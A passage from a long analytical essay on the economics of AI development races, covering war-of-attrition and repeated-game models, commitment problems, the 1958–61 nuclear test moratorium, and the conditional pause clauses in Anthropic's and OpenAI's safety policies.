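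In the worked example, an income that starts at 1 is worth 1/d, where d is the sum of the discount rate r, the hazard λ and the rate of any decline in the profit.

If both firms race for ever, each firm's profit grows at α − β, which offsets part of the loss. Racing is worth

1/(r + λ − α + β)

If a firm stops and its rival never notices, its profit shrinks at rate β while the hazard continues. An unnoticed stop is worth

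1/(r + λ + β)

If both stop now, the hazard disappears and each firm is worth 1/r. With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, racing for ever is worth 1.18, an unnoticed stop 0.74 and a joint stop 10. (These are the paper's numbers. They break its own condition that r be larger than α − β, but the formulas above only need r + λ to be larger.)

Most first stoppers would eventually be noticed. At rate ω, the firm's falling income turns into a safe one worth 1/r for each unit of profit it has left, so stopping first is worth

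(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω)

Setting this equal to the value of racing for ever gives the critical detection rate:

ω = rα/(λ − α + β)

With the numbers above, that is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, an average lag of fifteen years. If the average lag is longer, a firm that expects its rival to race until it hears otherwise does better by racing too. Both firms racing forever is then an equilibrium, and disaster is certain in it. But there are still other equilibria in which both stop.

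The firm that is still racing when its rival stops also has a value we can compute. Its profit grows at rate α until it hears the news, so α comes off the denominator where the first stopper had to add β:

(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ − α + ω)

| Average lag | Chance the rival notices before a disaster | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never noticed | 0% | 0.74 | 1.67 |
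| 30 years | 3% | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 15 years | 6% | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 5 years | 17% | 1.94 | 3.75 |
| 1 year | 50% | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 years | 91% | 8.90 | 9.53 |
| None | 100% | 10 | 10 |

When the hazard is 100% a year, the average wait for a disaster is only one year, so a lag of fifteen years is very long. At the critical rate, the rival has a 1 in 16 chance of noticing the stop in time. Stopping first is still worthwhile at that rate because racing for ever has so little value. With a lag of one year, stopping first is worth about four times as much as racing for ever.

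So the loss from stopping first is enough by itself to keep these firms racing only if detection is extremely slow. The last column shows a better reason for delay. With a one-year detection lag, a firm gets 4.68 by stopping first and 6.88 if its rival stops first, so each would rather wait for the other. This is again a war of attrition, and it begins at the point where detection is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

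### How long the waiting lasts

In this example, if the detection rate is above 1/15, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. When detection is fast, the reward for outlasting the rival is small, because the rival's stop soon becomes known. The reward is roughly (α + β)/(rω), or 7.5/ω here. While neither firm stops, each loses (λ − α + β)/r, or 7.5 a year. Dividing this loss by the reward, as in Maynard Smith's contest, implies that each firm gives up at a rate of about ω and so holds out for about one detection lag. This estimate ignores the possibility that the rival has already stopped unnoticed, so we should trust only its order of magnitude.

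Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, with fast enough detection, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most proportional to the lag. But with the numbers above, this bound applies only if the average lag is shorter than about three weeks, and even a lag of less than four days allows an expected overshoot of up to about two months. For lags between three weeks and fifteen years, the theory guarantees that the firms would stop eventually but sets no limit on when. At a hazard of 100% a year, the disaster may well happen before they stop.

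Firms can tolerate slower detection when the hazard is higher, because a higher hazard reduces the value of an endless race more than the value of a stop that the rival will eventually notice. They can also tolerate slower detection when a rival's progress does more damage to their profits, because the damage lasts as long as the race does, but a stop ends it once the rival notices. Firms need faster detection when they are more impatient or gain more from their own progress.

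If λ fell from 1 to 0.6, the longest tolerable lag would fall from fifteen years to seven. If λ fell below 0.5, the value of α, a firm would keep racing even after it learned that its rival had stopped, so faster detection would not help. In this example, whether the hazard is higher than the growth rate of profits matters more than whether news takes a month or a year. If a firm suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever the rival sees, racing to disaster can be the only equilibrium.

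### Customers, staff and capital

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate what a lead in AI is worth, though its parameters, like Fudenberg and Koh's, are illustrative. It models three developers going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a scenario borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the transition at full speed, with half of all computing power going to research on stronger models, takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

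In Gan's model, one winner takes half of the industry's value as a prize, and the three developers share the other half equally. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by 2.5. If two developers are level and the third is a year ahead, the leader has a 55% probability of winning the prize. If the third is a year behind, the model's formula gives that developer a probability of about 17%. Compared with a level race, and leaving aside catastrophe and discounting, a developer that is a year behind loses about a quarter of its expected value, and one that is a year ahead gains about a third.

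But Gan chose the sensitivity to a head start so that three self-interested developers would put half their computing power into research, as the scenario assumes. The figures show how much a lead would have to be worth for developers with these payoffs to race that hard, and he did not measure any of them.

In the same model, the three developers do best jointly if they almost stop, with each using only 0.06% of its computing power for research and taking 69 months. If only one adopts this pace, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power and arrive after about 20 months. The slow developer's chance of winning falls from one third to about 1%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, because each developer's work adds to the danger. When we put these figures into Gan's payoff formula, the slow developer's expected payoff is about a fifth lower than if it had raced,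 even though it is much more likely to survive. If all three adopted the slow pace, the risk would fall to 6%, and each developer's expected payoff would be more than three times as high as in the race.

So the third premise holds in a weaker form in Gan's model. A developer that slows down alone loses nearly all its chance of leading the industry, but it improves safety somewhat. In *Racing to Ruin*, safety does not improve at all if only one of two evenly matched firms stops.

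Gan also estimates how much of the haste comes from the prize and how much from each developer's neglect of the harm it does to the others. In his baseline, a racing developer accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the accumulated hazard by 8.3 percentage points, while three developers acting together would accept it for 0.25 points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points, though this division follows largely from his assumption about how hard the developers race. When he removes the two causes one at a time and averages the results over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the extra catastrophe risk if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. The two causes also reinforce each other. Without the prize, the developers would put only 0.33% of their computing power into research, and if each counted the full harm of its own work, they would put in 3.1%.

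*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

None of these models separates customers, staff and capital, which a developer could lose at different speeds. Customers are probably the easiest to win back. A company that stops developing can keep selling its existing AI models, and customers who find them good enough have little reason to leave. It can also serve more customers with the computing power it no longer needs for research. The developers in Gan's model do this, but he leaves the revenue out of their payoffs, so he may overstate the cost of slowing down. Customers who need the best AI model available are the most likely to leave, and a rival that stops last can keep them as long as its lead lasts.

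Losing staff could do more lasting damage. Researchers who want to build the most advanced systems can move to a company that still does so, and they take what they know with them. The first company to stop then loses those people, and its rival speeds up. Neither model includes this effect. In both, a developer's progress depends on its own time or computing power, so a stop by one never makes the other faster.

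Capital may be the tightest constraint on a company that stops first after promising its investors rapid growth. The company would still have to pay for data centres it ordered for future models, while investors might value it only for the models it already has. The last company to stop can raise money because of its lead. A shortage of capital should weigh less on a government programme, because a state can pay for idle laboratories out of taxes. Any estimate of these losses is a guess, and their size depends on whether investors, researchers and customers expect other developers to stop too. If they expect the whole industry to stop within months, they have much less reason to leave.

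### Where the model is doubtful

Assuming that a firm can never restart probably overstates what it loses by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption by arguing that teams and infrastructure are expensive to rebuild. But a developer could halt for a month, see whether anyone follows and resume if nobody does, and it would lose much less than by giving up for good. A rival that follows could also resume, though, so a joint stop would no longer be certain to last and would be worth less than 10. Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms vary their pace instead.

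It is also doubtful that the danger would end when development does, since someone could still steal or misuse the systems already built. An appendix to *Racing to Ruin* covers the case in which the hazard stays permanently at the highest level it has reached. Stopping is less attractive here because it keeps the danger from growing but doesn't remove it. A firm facing a frozen rival then compares the growth rate of its profits with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the contest example, this ratio never exceeds κ = 0.4, while profits grow at 0.8 for level firms with γ = 1. The ceiling of 3.5 years therefore disappears, and instant observation no longer guarantees any limit to the race. Without rivalry, the stopping point is still about 1.0.

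The same appendix lets the hazard depend on how many firms are active. The ceiling is then the point at which the danger from one firm operating alone would be enough to make it stop. The danger may be much greater when several firms race at once, but this does not lower the guaranteed ceiling.

The frontier also has more than two developers, and Gan finds that extra rivals make each one more reluctant to slow down. To accept a month's delay, a developer requires the hazard to fall by 5.0 percentage points with two developers, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four, if the total danger at a given pace stays the same. With three or more, the first developer to stop also has to wait for several rivals to notice and respond, and the danger lasts until the slowest of them has stopped.

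Finally, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard exactly, while real developers have to guess it, and a low guess makes them stop later. If both firms in the contest example believed that λ₀ was 0.1 when it was really 0.2, the ceiling would rise from 3.5 years to 5.2, and the chance of a disaster before they reached it would be 97%.

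## Why a promise to stop does not bind

In Fudenberg and Koh's contest example, both firms would do better to stop together after one year than to race for three and a half. But a promise to stop then would be worthless, because each firm would earn more by carrying on once the other had stopped.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper loses his nerve and would like to let his victim go, and the victim would gladly promise never to identify him. But both know that the victim, once free, would have good reason to go to the police. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. This would give the victim a reason to keep his promise, so the kidnapper could let him go. Schelling also wrote that a company benefits from its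 legal "right" to be sued, because without it nobody could rely on the company's promises.

A promise binds a developer that would lose more than it gains by breaking it. In the worked example with a hazard of 2% a year, a developer whose rival has stopped gains about 29 by continuing (229 instead of 200). If breaking its promise would lose it customers, staff and goodwill worth 40, it will stop. But if the rival is still racing, the developer gains about 86 by racing too (143 instead of 57), so a penalty of 40 won't make it stop. A promise to stop whatever others do therefore needs a much larger penalty to bind than a promise to stop only if the others do too.

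### What counts as a commitment problem

States sometimes go to war even though a settlement would spare both sides the costs of fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives commitment problems as one reason, since at least one side would have an incentive to renege on the settlement. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. More information wouldn't help, because they already understand each other perfectly. Repeated dealings wouldn't help either, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

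A lack of information is a different obstacle. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's forces. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise if Russia would too, but they could not prove their strength. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and the Japanese would have lost some of their advantage by revealing how they planned to win. If Russia could have seen Japan's real strength, the two countries might have found a settlement that both wanted to keep.

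People can also fail to coordinate when they have no conflict. Schelling's example is a couple who lose each other in a department store. They only need to settle on a meeting place, since neither would then have a reason to go elsewhere. Fearon thinks two states in a stag hunt should be able to solve their problem almost as easily by talking. This seems too optimistic for AI developers. In the worked example with a 5% hazard, a developer that intends to race gets 160 if its rival stops and only 100 if the rival races. A developer therefore has a reason to say it will stop, whether or not it plans to.

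Powell (2006) warns in *War as a Commitment Problem* that "commitment problem" is only a label if it means no more than that states have no government above them. To explain a particular war, one has to show how the inability to commit leads to fighting. This warning also applies to the fourth premise, that no developer can bind itself to stop. In the worked example, that premise matters only when the hazard is below 3%, because above that neither developer would gain by breaking a joint stop.

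Powell also argues that a prize only one side can have creates a commitment problem. Fearon had treated such prizes as a separate obstacle. Two developers who both wanted to be first could toss a coin and avoid the cost and danger of a race, but the loser would still have a reason to race.

### Why a fast shift in power makes it worse

Fearon's model of preventive war shows why speed matters. Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1 unit a year. Both discount the future by 10% a year, so having all of it forever is worth 10 units. This year either state would have a 50% chance of winning a war and taking everything, but from next year A's chance will be 80%. Fighting a war would reduce B's payoff by 1 unit.

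If the two states agreed to split the prize equally for ever, each would get 5. B expects only 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting now, so it prefers the split, and so does A if a war would cost it anything. But next year B would expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 from a war, so A will be able to demand nine tenths of the prize. The most A can offer now is everything this year, which, together with the tenth B will get later, is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to B. B therefore attacks this year, even though the states agree on all these numbers.

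With p₁ and p₂ for A's chance of winning now and next year, δ for the discount factor (here 0.9) and c for what the war costs B, the condition for an attack is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In the example, the left side is 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. If A's chance rose by three percentage points a year for ten years instead, the left side would be negative throughout and B would not attack. The total shift would be the same, but B would lose so little each year that A could make up for it by giving B a larger share in the meantime.

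Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain first strikes and disputes over things that strengthen their owner in later disputes, such as the Golan Heights. The AI frontier could be one of them. A leading developer might promise its rivals that if they let it win, it will then slow down and share the benefits. But once it has won, they may be unable to enforce that promise. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

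The speed of AI progress also affects how well a joint stop can hold. If six months of secret work produced only a slightly better model, the other developers could restart and catch up, and that threat might deter cheating. RAND's model relies on a similar threat when each country stays cautious only until another accelerates. If six months were enough to win outright, the threat would be useless because the developers that had kept their word would already have lost. People who expect AI progress to have diminishing returns, as Arbel and Tokson do, should therefore have more confidence in an unenforced stop than people who expect explosive progress.

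### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. In March 1958, after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop but reserved the right to resume if the others carried on. They did, and it resumed in September. The month before, President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open in Geneva, as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. He would renew the offer each year if the talks made progress on inspection. Britain made a similar offer.

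The United States set off more than thirty devices in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but that he would hold off on testing for the time being. After that, all three countries stopped.

Each side could detect the other's large explosions. Tests in the atmosphere leave radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. Small underground tests were much harder to detect. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides outlined a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, which they thought could detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons. The governments never built it, and new American data suggested that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. The two sides also had not settled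 what counted as a test. During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the American government did not regard as weapons tests.

At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the American pledge not to test nuclear weapons lapse and promised only to give notice before resuming. The Soviet government had said that it would not test unless the Western powers did. But France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government later warned that continued French tests might force it to resume. In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests. At the end of August, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming, and it set off the first bomb on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than fifty tests, including the most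 powerful man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

The nuclear test moratorium ended because the Soviet Union decided that it had more to gain from testing, and the only penalties it faced were bad publicity and new American tests. Preparing in secret also gave it a head start. Poor detection was not the cause, since the Soviet government announced its decision publicly. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He added that a free society cannot keep its best scientists working on experiments that may never take place. A company that paused for an unknown length of time would have the same difficulty with its researchers.

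Still, the testing stop lasted 34 months with nobody to enforce it. It's hard to know how much the promises contributed, because both sides had just finished large test series and had plenty of data to study. It also helped that a few months of extra tests would not have let either side disarm the other. An unenforced stop in AI would be more fragile if a few months' lead could be decisive.

The French tests in the Sahara also gave Moscow an argument for breaking its promise, because the promise was conditional on what other countries did. AI companies have put similar conditions into their safety policies.

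### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

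Anthropic's promise to stop included an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's footnotes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

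Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026, though it kept the safeguards it already had. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) also complains that governments have been slow and that the thresholds were so ambiguous that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. It adds that one company might find it impossible to achieve some of the later safeguards.

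Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, as Futurism reported. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A promise to stop does not bind a developer in this way if the developer can revise it when it wants to continue.

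Kaplan's claim is correct in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Gan's, where one developer's slowdown makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely. Neither model includes the benefit Williams and Freund describe. They think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. A company that publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and then releases the model anyway won't have the same effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

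Even so, Williams and Freund come down narrowly on Anthropic's side. They had never thought the company was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very burdensome response. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but considers it more honest to break them officially now than silently later. Chris Painter, who directs the AI evaluation group METR, liked the new emphasis on transparency but, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which one rationalisation follows another.

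The timing is what one would expect from a commitment problem, because a promise about a distant event is easy to make and the temptation to renege grows as the event approaches. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of its thresholds, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a more demanding one. This doesn't show that Anthropic's stated reasons were insincere. It had said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

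Anthropic was also free to release itself from its promise. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a group of trustees. No outsider has to agree, though the company must publish a change by the day it takes effect.

### Pledges that depend on a rival

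Version 3.4 still contains commitments to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or that AI has doubled the pace of progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such a case, it will delay for as long as it takes to match their standard. In a close race with a careless rival, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

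Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if competitors fell short, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards, which it will tighten if competitors do well. This matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. It still had a duty to pause in that case under the old policy, but under the new one it has a duty to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack this information.

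OpenAI made a similar reservation when it published the second version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. According to the press report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the reservation may change. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025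 announcement.

OpenAI's pledge to stop doesn't bind it, because OpenAI judges for itself whether the pledge's conditions hold. A conditional promise can bind if someone else can make that judgment. For example, an insurer promises to pay only if the house burns down, but it can't avoid paying by declaring that there was no fire, because a court can decide otherwise.

A bigger weakness is that OpenAI's clause permits an adjustment when a developer is under most pressure to relax its safeguards. This happens when a rival has released something without them and is winning customers with it. The pledge can still bind against other temptations, such as saving money on tests or being the first to release something dangerous. And if every developer kept such a pledge, none would trigger the exception.

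One careless developer could lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 10, and two developers are at 8 when a third releases a dangerous system with safeguards of 3. The other two could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but each developer could argue that its own change added little risk. Williams and Freund saw the same incentive in Anthropic's old escape clause.

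*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) presents a preliminary model in which voluntary commitments can sustain a delay if rivals can observe them and detect any deviation. Firms in this equilibrium keep their word because they never gain by breaking it. Qi offers Anthropic's policy as an example of such a commitment, but only part of it is easy to observe. Competitors could read the new policy on the day it came out, but they might never have known if Anthropic had secretly trained a model that the old policy prohibited.

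## What could make a joint slowdown hold

A slowdown can last without binding promises as long as each developer expects to lose by ending it. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, so it cannot punish a rival that carries on. Fudenberg and Koh drop this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). In this model, firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like, so each can respond to a rival that speeds up by doing the same.

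### When the threat of a new race is enough

Two firms can each develop their technology at any speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger until either firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, at which point both firms face a chance of a disaster that ends all profits. A pause doesn't remove this hazard until safety has caught up. As before, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, but α is now always larger than β. Pacing means keeping level with safety by moving at speed g.

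By pacing instead of racing, a firm gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets (1 − g)β of that back, because the rival's progress now does it less damage. So slowing down together pays if the hazard is above

(1 − g)(α − β)

A firm that is slightly ahead can also remove the danger by slowing down alone, but only until its rival catches up. This pays if the hazard is above

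(1 − g)α

If the hazard grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety, the model's two cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race worth the same to the firms as the growing hazard does.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, the discount rate r is 3, and safety advances at half the maximum speed, so g = 1/2. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Two level firms that pace forever are each worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.40, per unit of current profit. If they race forever, each is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β), also per unit of current profit, where λ is the effective hazard.

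| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | Pacing only |

The middle row shows the commitment problem. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where one firm is level with safety and has a small lead over a rival that always races. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, its payoff is 0.3396. If it races from the start, its payoff is 0.3448. Slowing down would trade its lead for only a short spell of safety, so it races. But if the leader expected the rival to start pacing too once it caught up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.37, and the leader would choose it even though the danger is the same.

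The threat of renewed racing can sustain a joint slowdown. Suppose both firms pace, but will race forever if either one stops pacing. A firm that breaks this arrangement gets a future worth about 0.34 instead of 0.40, so it has no reason to break it. The threat is credible as long as the hazard stays below the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that will always race. Above that cutoff the threat would not be credible, but the firms don't need it there.

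When the hazard is low, the threat of a race deters neither firm. At 0.3, both prefer racing. No other punishment would work either, because a firm that starts level with safety can get at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. The argument's second premise, that developers would rather all stop than all continue, is false in this case. The public might still want them to slow down, since firms in this model lose only their profits in a disaster.

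Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less speed. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.3 would be enough to support pacing. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. In Gan's model, more productive safety research makes developers race harder, which cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain. Developers in his model fix their research effort at the outset, so they can't punish one another later. This may be why he concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

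Pacing also has to begin early enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the model's formulas imply that the leader would rather race permanently than wait for its rival if its lead were about three times as large as in the example. Two evenly matched firms would also keep racing if they were already too far ahead of safety. If the discount rate of 3 means 10% a year, they would pause only if safety could catch up within about four years. Secrecy is another obstacle, since a firm that hides its internal systems can build a lead before its rival responds.

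### If one developer could win for good

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum post, objects to a coordinated pause mainly because resuming the race would not punish a developer that had already won. Superintelligence could let a developer win without making it all-powerful if, above some level of capability, the developers behind could no longer catch up and gave in. A developer might cross this threshold in secret, whereas a country that uses a nuclear weapon can expect retaliation within minutes.

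Players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation even if the game is certain to end eventually, contrary to the post's claim. A fixed chance of ending in each round only makes them care less about the future. In RAND's repeated game, AGI can arrive in any round, and the countries can still sustain caution. The more serious problem for a joint slowdown is that a developer can choose to end the game and profit by doing so.

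Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such victory, but we can add one to the example with a hazard of 0.9. Suppose a developer that breaks the slowdown has some chance of winning outright before its rival responds, and otherwise gets the racing payoff. If winning is worth ten times as much as pacing, a 1.5% chance is enough to make cheating worthwhile. If winning is worth twice as much, the chance has to be above 12%. So the objection has force even if a permanent win is quite unlikely.

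But one commenter on the post pointed out that the AI systems might be the only winners, in which case the developer that cheated would lose too. In the example, a 90% chance that the winning system causes a disaster would be enough to deter cheating, even if winning were worth ten times as much as pacing. If winning were worth twice as much, a 50% chance would be enough. The commenter added that the danger should fall as people learn to manage it, so a developer that expects to win has a reason to wait.

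*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* responds that the developers most likely to cheat are the most reckless ones. This seems right, so the average estimate of the danger is a poor guide to whether a pause would hold. A developer that puts the risk at 5% won't be deterred by a rival's estimate of 90%. The commenter also conceded that the temptation to cheat would return towards the end of a pause, when building the system had become nearly safe. Similarly, in Tan's model, verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final breakout unstable.

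The post's other argument uses minimax regret, a rule for decisions where the probabilities are unknown. You choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. This rule doesn't clearly favour cheating on a pause, because a state that cheats could build the system that kills everyone. The post leaves out that outcome when it argues for cheating. It compares only the permanent subordination a state might regret if it pauses with the limited penalty it might regret if it is caught cheating.

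### Whether one developer's caution spreads

The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model slows down because it expects its rival to follow. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Polborn of Vanderbilt, gives another reason why a rival might follow. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off.

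In a war of attrition, by contrast, a reputation for caution encourages rivals to hold out. This is probably because rivals in a war of attrition are waiting for each other to quit, whereas the Chicago firms are deciding how much speed they need, and they need less against a slower opponent.

Gan finds that if one developer slows down a little, the others follow only if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps whoever wins, where N is the number of developers. With two developers, they always follow. With three, the prize has to be more than three times as large, and with five, more than fifteen times. Below that threshold, they speed up, so one company's restraint could backfire in a crowded race. With three developers, the others do respond to a drastic slowdown by one, but even then risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if the same limit bound all three.

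The Chicago researchers also find that each firm puts more of its resources into speed when it has more competitors. This supports having fewer developers, or a public project designed to put safety first, which could encourage private firms to be more cautious. Restricting computing power can backfire when there are only a few firms, because they may put extra resources into safety as well as speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* claims only that such policies help in some environments. A public project would also have to avoid joining the race, which would be difficult for a government that feared losing to China.

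All this holds only if the cautious firm's commitment is credible. A company can usually rewrite its own safety policy, so the credibility would probably have to come from outside.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A developer could promise to slow down only once a certain number of named rivals had made the same promise. This addresses the third premise, that a developer loses its position if it stops alone, because nobody would have to stop alone. Hassabis said at Davos that he would probably support a pause if everyone joined, and a conditional promise would give him a way to commit to that in writing.

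In the first worked example, with a hazard of 5% a year, A needed to be more than 60% sure that B would stop. A pledge that takes effect only when both have signed removes that requirement. If B refuses, A keeps racing and still gets 100. If B signs, A gets 200 by signing and 100 by refusing. Signing can't hurt either developer, and once both have stopped, neither gains by starting again.

At a hazard of 2% a year, both developers should still sign, but each would then gain by breaking the pledge. The threshold of signatures gets them to join, but keeping them in the agreement would still take a penalty or the threat of a new race.

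The size of the threshold is another difficulty. Suppose there are five developers and the pledge takes effect when four have signed. Each would like to be the fifth, free to race while the others hold back, so they may all wait for someone else to sign. In the worked example, the danger also continues if even one developer keeps racing. A threshold of five solves both problems but gives every developer a veto. Vetoes of this kind have kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force since it opened for signature in 1996. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it.

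Companies could also start with less than a full stop. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan borrowed, suggests that companies could agree on a level of risk once they all trusted the same independent assessors. They could then lower that level step by step while checking that the others complied. But the group calls this very fragile, because one defection could restart the race.

Competition law may block even a pledge that everyone wants to keep. Antitrust clearance would let developers sign a contract that a court could enforce, which would counter the fourth premise, that they can't bind themselves. American law already offers a partial example. As Gan notes, the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He thinks his model supports treating limits on the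 pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Antitrust clearance could fail because it permits an agreement without requiring one, so a company that prefers to race can stay out. It could also protect a cartel. Companies that had agreed to delay their next models might welcome a few years without new competition, and the public would find it hard to tell how much of the delay was for safety.

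### A legal limit on speed

A government can hold developers to a slowdown that they could not commit to on their own. Because a law applies to every company in the country, no company has to trust its domestic rivals to hold back voluntarily.

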